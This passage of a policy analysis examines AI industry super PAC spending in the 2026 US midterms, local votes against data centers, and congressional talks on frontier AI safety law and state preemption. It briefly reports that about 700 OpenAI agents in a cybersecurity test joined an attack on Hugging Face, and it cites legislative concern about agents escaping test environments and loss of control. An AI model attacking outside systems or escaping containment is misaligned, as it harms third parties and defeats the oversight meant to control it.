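Local results were clearer. On election day, voters in ten states voted against data centers on 40 of 41 local measures, almost 20 of them in Ohio. Only Harwood, North Dakota, voted in the industry's favor. NDTV Profit instead counts 43 cities that voted for restrictions, perhaps because it includes votes from earlier in the year.

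The earliest anti-data-center referendum was in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where a developer planned a $15 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle. In April, residents voted about two to one to restrict future data centers (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*). Monterey Park, California, later permanently banned data centers with 88% of the vote (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*).

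Some measures stopped short of a ban. In Janesville, Wisconsin, the November measure would require voter approval for projects costing more than $450 million on parts of one industrial site, according to Ballotpedia (2026). A resident could support that and still welcome a smaller project. Such measures also tend to reach the ballot where a controversial project has already brought opponents together, so the 40 victories overstate how hostile the average American town is. Still, the industry lost 40 of the 41 contests, in states as different as Ohio and North Dakota, which is a very bad result.

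Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that by August both parties were running advertisements against data centers, and public opinion had turned from cautiously optimistic to mostly negative. The main complaints were about electricity, water and jobs. A voter could have those complaints without having an opinion on whether OpenAI or Anthropic should undergo a safety audit.

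### Why the networks avoided close races

In July Axios thought the biggest AI spending might still be to come. Carson had told CNBC that Public First planned to spend in 50 to 60 races, but it ended up supporting 17 congressional candidates and spent nothing on the general election until late October. By 26 October it had spent $1.1 million. It was reportedly putting $3 million behind Wiener that month, so some of that money was probably spent after that date.

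Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The network still reported $34 million in cash in late October, so Greg Brockman's decision to withhold his second $25 million cannot explain its caution.

Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the networks had realized how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, said the companies had underestimated "how much the public despises the data center buildout". An advertisement from an AI committee could hurt the candidate it was meant to help, because opponents could campaign against the committee's donors.

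The crypto committees' spending in close races supports this explanation. White counted $92.4 million from crypto and AI super PACs in 16 competitive general-election races, and most of it must have come from crypto because the AI networks spent so little there. If industry funds were simply unsuited to general elections, the crypto committees should have held back too.

Leading the Future had reasons to favor safe seats even without the backlash. A few hundred thousand dollars has more effect in a primary than in a Senate race with heavy national spending. MAGA Inc. alone spent $471 million in 2026, including $171 million in the last reporting period. Backing an incumbent who will win anyway also offends few people, which matters to a network that wants allies in both parties and would make enemies by helping one take a seat from the other.

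The network also needs fewer senators on its side than its opponents do, because it mainly wants to stop strict laws. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". A minority of senators can therefore block a bill, so the network doesn't have to decide who controls Congress.

Public First's retreat is more puzzling, since its cause was popular and it needs majorities to pass anything. It had already spent heavily on Bores. Its money also comes from people in the AI industry, and progressives had used that kind of funding against Valerie Foushee in North Carolina. Supporting both parties was another difficulty in November, because helping a Republican in a close race could have alienated the Democrats who were about to control the House.

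Both networks say they will continue. Leading the Future called its campaign a "multi-cycle effort" and pointed to 2028, for which it already has more than $20 million.

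## The Senate negotiations and the bills offered after the election

The best chance of a national AI law before the 2026 election was in the Senate. In September John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chairman, negotiated with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Cruz, who had defended the ten-year moratorium a year earlier, was now discussing a bill that would let the government keep a dangerous model off the market but would still override some state laws.

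### A duty of care and a power to block models

Lawmakers of both parties had become more worried over the summer. In July, nearly 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had resigned, partly because the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". A Reuters report, republished by Ya Libnan as *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), linked his warning to the growing alarm in Washington.

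Under the senators' proposal, developers of the most advanced models would owe a "duty of care" requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its models. Negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of an unsafe model, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

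This duty is close to the one California's SB 1047 would have imposed, but SB 1047 listed what a court should consider when judging a company's care. Reuters could not find out what the senators would count as reasonable. Without a definition, the duty could require a great deal or very little, depending on the Commerce Secretary.

The Senate proposal would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act in the House would instead limit states only on risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports.

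The Senate proposal would probably prevent a state from banning the release of models that could help someone build such a weapon, while the House bill does not expressly prevent this. The House bill might prevent a state from requiring developers to report cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide, but the Senate proposal probably would not.

On 10 September senators seemed close to agreement, and Gold reported that they might introduce a bill the following week (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). A day later she described a "rocky road ahead" because they disagreed about how far to go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). Cruz wrote that the legislation would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Klobuchar spoke more broadly of "the greatest risks posed by AI models" and wanted developers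 to work with government experts who would test the models. Her description could include cyberattacks and loss of control, the dangers the Hugging Face attack had made most obvious.

Klobuchar led the talks for the Democrats, although Maria Cantwell was the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee. Cantwell made her concerns about the legislation public on X on 9 September. Four weeks later she published her own framework, in which she described what she wanted in much more detail.

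MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reported that, under the framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm, including cyberattacks, loss of human control and agents that escape secure testing environments. Government and independent experts would test models continuously, and auditors would check that developers met the federal standards before release. Cantwell also wanted human oversight of AI decisions about jobs, health care and credit, and an emergency channel with China modelled on the Cold War "red phone".

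A duty of care lets each company choose its precautions and then defend them, whereas under Cantwell's framework federal scientists would first decide what those precautions had to achieve. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed her reliance on NIST because the agency's guidance is usually voluntary. But it is hard to call a standard voluntary if an auditor must confirm that a company has met it before the company releases a model. Cato also regretted that Cantwell had not addressed the patchwork of state laws. She has previously supported a uniform federal standard, so she may have been saving preemption for later negotiations.

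The senators were also short of time. The House planned to sit for only one week before the election and the Senate for three. On 14 September Trump said that existing law already gave the government adequate tools, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign new rules. Thune said the same day that Congress could guard against the most serious threats without giving up the country's lead in AI. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that two days later, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. The Senate left for its own recess without advancing a bill.

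### The letter of 16 September

On the day of the House Democrats' request, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders about the law those leaders were drafting. In the letter, which ARI (2026) published, the signatories set out three minimum conditions for a federal law. They wanted the government, rather than the companies, to set binding and enforceable safety standards. They also wanted audits to be mandatory and independent, and states to be free to go further than the federal law.

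The first condition goes well beyond the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which let developers write their own safety frameworks. The second is stricter than Illinois's audit rule if "independent" means a company may not choose and pay its own auditor, but the signatories did not define the word.

The third condition conflicted with the Senate proposal. The signatories opposed giving up "strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards", and they also wanted states to keep the right to exceed whatever Congress required. Any federal ceiling, however strict, would remove that right. The quoted phrase alone would allow trading state laws for stronger federal standards, which is Public First's policy.

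The signatories came from most parts of the alliance that had defeated the moratorium:

- AI safety advocates, including the Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Secure AI Project
- groups that campaign against corporate power or for consumers, including Public Citizen, Demand Progress Action, the Tech Oversight Project, Consumer Reports and Public Knowledge
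- Common Cause and Issue One, which work on democracy and money in politics
- Common Sense Media and Design It For Us, which work on young people's safety online
- the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group.

Alex Bores signed in his own name, as did Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Two of the three sponsors of SB 1047 in 2024 also signed, as did the national organisation behind Economic Security California Action, the third sponsor.

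No union signed the letter. In June, the leaders of the American Federation of Teachers and the Association of Flight Attendants had joined the criticism of Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The letter did not mention jobs, electricity prices or data centers, so it offered less to unions and to the populist funds, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which also did not sign. The Heritage Foundation, PauseAI and the privacy group EPIC did not sign either. Public First did not sign, but its leader, Brad Carson, runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, which did.

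Not signing doesn't prove that a group disagreed. It may not have been asked, and some research institutes avoid joint letters to Congress. The Institute for Law & AI did not sign, for example, but its researcher Charlie Bullock had called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

The letter is good evidence that the coalition had not broken up by the autumn of 2026. In 2025 its members only had to agree on what to oppose, but many of them now agreed on what a federal law should contain. Once senators were discussing the federal duties that AI safety advocates had long wanted, the advocates could have stopped defending state authority. Instead, they adopted the position of allies such as Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, who had complained in June that the House draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

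None of the signatories had to give anything up. They asked for both strong federal rules and state authority, and left out the subjects on which they were most likely to disagree. A vote on a bill that offered strong federal standards in return for limits on state laws would test the alliance much harder. Public Knowledge had already endorsed the FRONTIER Act despite such limits, according to Capitol Releases. It could consistently prefer a federal floor that states may exceed and still think the bill worth passing, but an ally that cared more about state authority might not endorse it.

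### What the companies offered

On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national AI safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The call was consistent with the company's position since 2024 that Washington should regulate frontier models. It came after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, when new rules looked more likely and OpenAI had a strong reason to help shape them. National rules can either set a minimum that states may exceed or bar states from going further, so the call did not resolve the dispute over state laws.

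Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

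The commitment is a real concession, because outside evaluators could find problems that a company would rather hide. Coordinating the pace of development is more convenient for Anthropic and OpenAI, because a slowdown that everyone observed would help the leading companies stay ahead. But in July Anthropic had also proposed eventually letting governments block dangerous models, which is much closer to what the senators were discussing.

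On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

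The accord therefore met only part of one of the letter's three conditions, because it promised outside audits without making them mandatory. Two weeks earlier, the letter's signatories had written that voluntary commitments go "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The accord let Trump respond to the summer's incidents without signing a law he had called unnecessary. Companies with different views on preemption could also easily accept it, because a voluntary agreement does not override state laws.

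By September few of the main participants still objected to audits in principle. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both the large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and third-party auditing. The remaining disagreements were over who would set the auditing standards and whether a state could require more than Congress did.

### Trahan's federal floor

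After the election, the people who wanted a floor were in a much stronger position. Democrats had won both chambers, with a Senate majority of 56 to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act. She promised the full text would follow but had not published it by 29 November, when Broadband Breakfast reported on the proposal.

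Trahan's office had earlier said that federal law would replace the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. In her new outline, Trahan calls for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override a state law only if the state law was less protective.

If Congress adopted this change and kept the July bill's other rules, a 72-hour deadline for reporting most incidents would replace California's 15-day one. The change would also affect a company that has trained a frontier model, earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI over three years. It earns enough to face the main duties in the state laws but has spent less than the $1 billion that would bring it under the main federal ones. The company could probably stop publishing a safety framework if the federal rules were a ceiling, but states could still require one if those rules were a floor.

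The wording of the full bill will matter because California's SB 53 is weaker than the July bill on deadlines but covers some companies that the federal rules would miss. Part of SB 53 would survive if judges compared each rule separately, but if they compared whole laws, they would have to decide whether its wider coverage outweighs its weaker deadlines.

Doug Fiefia's Utah bill, HB 286, would raise the same problem. He plans to reintroduce it as a state senator. In June he beat the incumbent, Dan McCay, by 69.5% to 30.5% in the Republican primary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The version he introduced this year gave companies 15 days to report incidents, a rule that a 72-hour federal deadline would override. It also gave whistleblowers a right to sue, which should survive because it falls outside the three areas.

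A floor gives companies less than they wanted, since they would still have to follow any stricter state law. At the debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the industry wanted a harmonised national approach. Keith reported that EPIC's Alan Butler suggested Congress could match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts, which would achieve much of that harmonisation without a ceiling. This would work only if Congress set the minimum high enough that states saw little reason to add to it.

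Trahan's other changes would make the federal rules stricter. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she was considering going ahead without him.

A floor would also limit the damage if the federal regulator turned out to be weak, because states could try to fill the gap, which a ceiling would prevent. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticized the July bill for creating an under secretary's position with little to support it. The bill left out the funding and the higher pay for technical experts that had been in the June draft.

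The table compares the letter's conditions with the main federal proposals. The last row combines the July text of the FRONTIER Act with the changes reported in November.

| | State laws | Who sets standards | Audits | Power to stop or correct a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, 16 September | Floor | Government | Mandatory and independent | Standards must be enforceable; no specific power named |
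| Senate talks, September | Overrides state laws on certain catastrophic risks | Companies take "reasonable" precautions, not yet defined | Government auditors test models | Government could block a release; the company could go to court |
| Cantwell's framework, October | Not addressed | NIST | Independent audits before release, plus continuous testing by government and outside experts | Developers must meet federal safeguards before release |
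| FRONTIER Act with Trahan's changes | Floor | Commerce sets minimum requirements for companies' frameworks | Outside organisations licensed by Commerce | Commerce Secretary may suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |

The Senate negotiators wanted broad power over individual models but had not agreed on a standard for using it. Cantwell had a clearer plan for setting standards and left open what would happen to state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act comes closest to the letter, though it would still let companies write their own frameworks, subject to a federal minimum. Under the July text, a company could still reject an assessor's advice if the danger was not imminent. If the danger was imminent, the secretary would have to justify any emergency order at a hearing if the developer requested one, according to Rep. Trahan's office (2026).

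Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. Maloy gave the two Democrats a Republican partner, while Trahan was at risk of losing hers. Beyer also became a co-chair of the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a group of more than two dozen House members from both parties who plan to help write AI bills and respond quickly to incidents.

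### Who will write the law

John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a Senate select committee to coordinate work on AI, because responsibility for it is spread across several committees. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland replied on 22 November by proposing a joint committee of both chambers, Kasanmascheff reported in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Under his plan, existing committees would keep working on near-term bills while the joint committee developed broader ones.

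A new committee might help Congress deal with subjects that span several existing ones. Obernolte and Trahan had split their June draft into 11 bills because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees. But a new committee would take time to set up, and incoming chairs were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Cantwell, who is in line to lead the Commerce Committee again, could lose influence to a new committee. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Van Hollen on 1 December, and Schumer had not said whether he supported creating one.

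Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined bill ready for a floor vote in December. Neither is known to have happened by early December. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Even with their new majorities, Democrats will need at least four Republican senators to reach 60 votes, assuming every Democrat supports the bill. Overriding a Trump veto would take at least 11 Republican senators, if everyone voted, and about 30 House Republicans. A floor will help keep Democrats together but make those Republicans harder to find, so going ahead without Obernolte could make the revised bill easier to pass in the House but much harder to enact.

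In 2025 Steve Scalise tried to use the annual defense bill to block state AI laws. After the November election, he and his allies made no known attempt to do the same with the new defense bill. The argument over that bill was about exports of advanced chips to China, which Anthropic and Public First both want to restrict. As of 23 November, a proposed Senate amendment would have banned exports of some of the most powerful chips, but the version the House had passed contained nothing comparable. Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, both supported adding restrictions to the final bill.

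## Whether the spending changed the law

Election money can affect a law by changing who holds office, frightening legislators, getting donors access to them, changing what candidates talk about, or provoking so much anger that it helps the other side. Judging any of these effects requires asking what would have happened without the money.

The two AI spending networks, Leading the Future and Public First, can't yet have changed a law by changing who votes on it. Leading the Future started work in August 2025, and Public First followed late that year. Nearly all the legislators who voted on the AI laws enacted by December 2026 had won their seats before either network existed, and the members of Congress elected in November 2026 would not take office until January 2027. Any effect the networks have had so far came through fear, access, public debate or backlash.

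### The main bills compared

| Bill | Industry position | Money involved | Outcome | Likeliest other cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Most companies against; Anthropic gave qualified support after amendments | Lobbying; no AI super PAC existed | Newsom vetoed it | The governor's objections to its design |
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Anthropic against; many others wanted fewer state laws | Lobbying; no AI super PAC existed | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 | Republican governors and populists |
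| California SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic for; trade groups against | Leading the Future launched a month before the signing | Became law, with no general duty of care | Risk of a second veto |
| Preemption in the defense bill, 2025 | Leading the Future's network for | $10 million campaign for preemption | Congress left it out | Supporters offered no meaningful federal standard |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025–26 | Trade groups against; Anthropic had doubts | More than $350,000 in lobbying contracts and advertisements against this and other bills; first advertisement against Bores | Became law after a rewrite | Hochul's wish to match California; Trump's order |
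| Utah HB 286, 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Died in the state senate | White House pressure |
| Illinois SB 3444, 2026 | OpenAI for, then against its liability protection; Anthropic against | Lobbying, amount not reported | Never left committee | Protection for careless companies was hard to defend |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic for; trade groups against | Lobbying, amount not reported | Became law | Similar laws in two other states; changes for Republicans |
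| FRONTIER Act and Senate talks, 2026 | OpenAI wanted national rules; companies differed on details | $70 million to $80 million on advertisements about federal candidates | Neither had passed by early December | Safety incidents helped; lack of time and disputes over state laws hurt |

The defense bill is the clearest case of AI money going directly into a fight over a law, and the side that spent it lost. Supporters of strict rules suffered their biggest defeat when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, eleven months before Leading the Future was founded. California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act both lack SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Even without super PACs, Hochul could have copied California's law, and company lobbyists would have urged her to soften the RAISE Act. So most of the weakening would probably have happened without election money, though perhaps not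 without lobbying.

The lack of a federal law is harder to interpret, because Congress passes few laws on any subject. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told WUWM in June that "there seems to be little energy being spent" on writing federal standards before the midterms. Inaction also doesn't give Leading the Future what it wants, since state AI laws stay in force until Congress overrides them.

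### Whether advertisements change votes

If the advertisements changed who won, the new Congress could still write a different law than its predecessor would have. The best evidence on this comes from experiments in which a campaign contacts some voters and leaves a random group of similar voters alone, and which compare how the two groups vote. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments and added nine studies of their own, conducted with a national canvassing organization in 2015 and 2016.

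In general elections, campaign contact during the last two months raised a candidate's share of the vote by an estimated average of 0.13 percentage points among the voters it reached (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). That is about one voter in 800, which the two researchers regard as zero. The average effect in their own studies was also zero, even though canvassers talked to voters face to face.

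The researchers attribute this to the party label. By the autumn most voters know which candidate belongs to their party and have heard both sides' arguments, so another leaflet seldom changes their minds. The researchers found two exceptions. Messages sent many months before the vote sometimes worked at first, but the effect faded before election day. Campaigns could also win votes when the opposing candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign spent heavily on finding voters who might be swayed by it. A group attacking a supporter of data centers might benefit from the second exception, but only if it paid to find those voters.

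Most of these experiments tested mail, phone calls and canvassing, but super PACs spend much of their money on television. The pooled results for the last two months include only two television experiments, and neither found a clear effect. Television may have a larger effect in races for Congress than in presidential races, because voters know less about the candidates. The experiments also can't measure what happens when an advertisement changes news coverage or leads a candidate to take a new position.

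### Little-known candidates in primaries

Advertising is most likely to change the result when a little-known candidate runs in a primary. The candidates all belong to the same party, so voters can't choose between them by party label. A Democrat choosing among eight candidates in Manhattan might recognize only two or three of them, and a few advertisements could supply most of what she knows about the rest.

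The effect Kalla and Broockman found in primaries is less clear than they say. The average was 4.5 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 10.4, so the true effect could be zero. The two most precise of the seven estimates were much smaller, at 0.4 points for automated calls and 1.4 points for mail. None of the seven was for television.

A small effect could have decided the North Carolina primary. Nida Allam would have won if about 0.5% of voters had switched to her from Valerie Foushee. A mailing that won Foushee the votes of 1.4% of its recipients would have made that difference if it had reached a little over a third of the voters. In New York, Alex Bores would have needed between 2% and 3% of voters to switch to him. One mailing with the same effect could not have moved that many even if every voter had received it, though months of mail and television might have.

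*Estimating the persuasive effects of advertising in presidential primary elections* (Bird and Peress, 2025) studied television advertising from 2000 to 2016, using surveys of more than 800,000 people. Campaigns advertise most in states about to hold a primary, but television markets cross state lines, so people in neighboring states see advertisements meant for other voters. Studying those viewers helps separate the effect of the advertisements from the campaigns' reasons for choosing where to run them.

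Advertisements helped the candidates who ran them about as much as earlier research had found in general elections, and attack ads helped them more than positive ones. But attacks reduced support only for candidates who were already polling well. Candidates with little support typically gained when a rival attacked them, and voters seemed to think those candidates' chances had improved.

This fits Encode's account that Bores rose from single digits to a near tie for the lead. The early attacks may have helped him and the later ones may have hurt him. The comparison is inexact because rival candidates paid for the presidential advertisements, and voters may learn less about a candidate's chances from an outside group's attack than from a rival's.

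Without any AI money, Micah Lasher would still have had his endorsements and the $10 million that a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent on him (reported by HR NEWS, citing NOTUS). Bores would have had much less help and press coverage, and a wider loss would have been more likely than a win.

Leading the Future put $27.38 million into primaries because it thought spending there did more to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI, according to TechCrunch reporting summarized in UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. The Texas Tribune (2026) credited about $372,000 of the group's advertising with helping Chris Gober win an open Republican primary in Texas, though nobody has shown that he would have lost without it.

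Some November races in California resembled primaries because both candidates were Democrats. In one, Guardrails Alliance attacked Representative Jimmy Gomez and spent another $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him. Of all the AI committees' general-election spending, this may have had the best chance of deciding a race.

### Deterring legislators

A fund can also influence legislators without defeating any of them, if they avoid AI bills for fear of becoming its next target. Good evidence of this would be legislators saying they softened or dropped a bill because of the money, or bills being consistently weaker where a fund had threatened to spend.

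Most of the evidence is second-hand. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told WIRED that Leading the Future had tried to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI safety altogether, Daily Caller News Foundation reported. The researcher Molly White described the same strategy, and one of Lapowsky's sources had a hunch that it had worked on Hochul. Haworth and White are critics of the industry, and they describe what the network was trying to do, not what legislators did. But politicians who backed down would have little reason to admit it, and bills that nobody writes leave no record, so deterrence could be more common than the evidence suggests.

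Legislators' public behavior suggests that the spending did not deter them from regulating AI. After the first advertisements against Bores, state lawmakers filed dozens of chatbot bills, and the Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously. In the best-documented cases of deterrence, in Utah and Virginia, the pressure came from the White House.

Leading the Future did not boast about Bores's defeat. When Axios asked about it, Josh Vlasto said the network would keep backing candidates who want a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Nathan Calvin of Encode took this as a sign that the network knew it had not caused the loss. The network may have wanted to avoid more bad publicity, but a group that hopes to scare legislators normally has good reason to advertise its victories.

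### The crypto precedent

People expected AI money to frighten Congress largely because of Fairshake, the crypto network that had spent $133 million in 2024.

House Democrats' support for crypto market bills rose only slightly after Fairshake's spending. In May 2024, 71 of them voted for a bill to regulate crypto markets, and in July 2025, 78 voted for a similar one. Another 2025 bill, on digital tokens tied to the dollar, won the votes of 102 House Democrats and became law, but it was narrower and easier to support.

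This comparison may understate Fairshake's influence. The 2024 vote came two months after Katie Porter's defeat, so some Democrats may already have feared the group. But Trump had embraced the industry by 2025, so that year's votes are hard to attribute to Fairshake alone.

Leicht argued before the 2026 races that the method would be expensive to copy. Politicians lost little by giving in to the crypto industry, but on AI they might gain more votes by resisting than the fund's advertisements could take away. A few frightening examples would then not be enough, so the fund would have to spend in every race it cared about. Leicht also expected opponents to raise money of their own and candidates to benefit from presenting themselves as the industry's targets. Both predictions came true in Bores's campaign, although he lost.

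The opposing money matters because it gives legislators some protection. Democrats whom Fairshake threatened in 2024 had no comparable fund to turn to, but after Public First spent millions defending Bores, legislators who wrote AI laws could hope for similar help.

AI committees also had less money than Fairshake, which spent $166 million in 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. That was about twice what AI committees on all sides spent on advertisements about federal candidates.

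### Access to lawmakers

The evidence that donors get meetings is firmer. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman 2016) describes an experiment in which a political organization asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom were campaign donors. The organization told only a random selection of the offices that they were donors. According to Election Law Blog, 2.4% of offices that expected ordinary constituents offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 12.5% of those that expected donors.

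These donors were not wealthy. In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, the researchers noted that none had mentioned super PAC gifts, and argued that big donors must find it even easier to be heard. That is probably right, but the experiment measured meetings, not votes or changes to bills. It also does not show why offices prefer donors. The offices may hope for more money, or expect donors to be better informed or more likely to vote, as the researchers acknowledged in remarks quoted by ThinkProgress.

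AI executives and companies were betting that election spending would let them influence bills in Congress, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). By the end of June, the two networks had spent at least $44 million on races involving 40 House and Senate candidates. Michael Beckel of Issue One told WUWM that such spending shapes "who is at the table" when lawmakers write legislation.

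But the companies could already influence legislation without super PACs. Anthropic won changes to SB 1047 before any AI super PAC existed. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia together spent $50.9 million on lobbying Congress in 2025, according to Issue One. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.56 million on lobbying, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1.02 million, nearly twice as much as a year earlier.

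To estimate how much campaign money added to lobbying, one could look for bills whose sponsors, after receiving campaign support, made changes that lobbyists had already sought without success. Groups that want to block a bill need less of the access that campaign money brings than groups that want to pass one. As NDTV Profit pointed out, a bill's opponents can stop it in either chamber or persuade the president to veto it, while its supporters have to succeed at every stage.

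### What candidates talked about

Many of the advertisements bought with AI money, including those for Gober, were about subjects other than AI. ArcaMax reported that one for Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, quoted Trump's praise of her, and that another told Oregon Democrats that Representative Val Hoyle was "standing up to big pharma". Advertisements like these may win a candidate's gratitude, but they are unlikely to change what voters think about AI law.

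Florida was an exception. Public First ran advertisements for Byron Donalds that cited his apparent opposition to federal preemption, according to Politico reporting relayed by Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Leading the Future supported him too. Donalds also signaled support for Governor Ron DeSantis's AI proposals, so he had reasons within his own party to favor state rules regardless of what either network wanted.

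Allam and Bores both campaigned against the donors, and Bores told The Intercept that Leading the Future's spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He had an obvious interest in that interpretation. AI would have come up in 2026 anyway, because towns were fighting over data centers and AI agents had attacked a well-known company. One could estimate the effect of the money by comparing how often candidates discussed AI in similar districts with and without AI advertising, before and after the ads began.

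### The backlash

The clearest effect of Leading the Future's spending was to create opponents. Public First and Guardrails Alliance both formed in response to it. Guardrails Alliance's backers include John O'Farrell, a former general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, according to Arizona Capitol Times. Because of the spending, the network also lost Greg Brockman's second donation and the support of Ron Conway, who started a separate effort to repair Silicon Valley's relations with Democrats.

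There is less evidence that voters punished candidates helped by AI money. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 3,000 likely voters, about three-quarters said that support from AI committees would make them less likely to back a candidate, according to Arab 48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026). Respondents were more worried about election spending by AI companies than by the crypto industry or AIPAC. But the pollster had just told them who was paying, which many voters never find out. Foushee and Wiener both won after their opponents made AI money an issue.

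The backlash may have affected legislation in Illinois. OpenAI reversed its position there while employees were complaining about Brockman's donations, and it may have wanted to repair its reputation. But SB 3444 already looked unlikely to pass, and Illinois legislators were considering dozens of other AI bills regardless of what super PACs did in New York.

Anthropic's Mythos model and the attack on Hugging Face explain Congress's growing interest in strict federal rules better than anger at the super PACs does.
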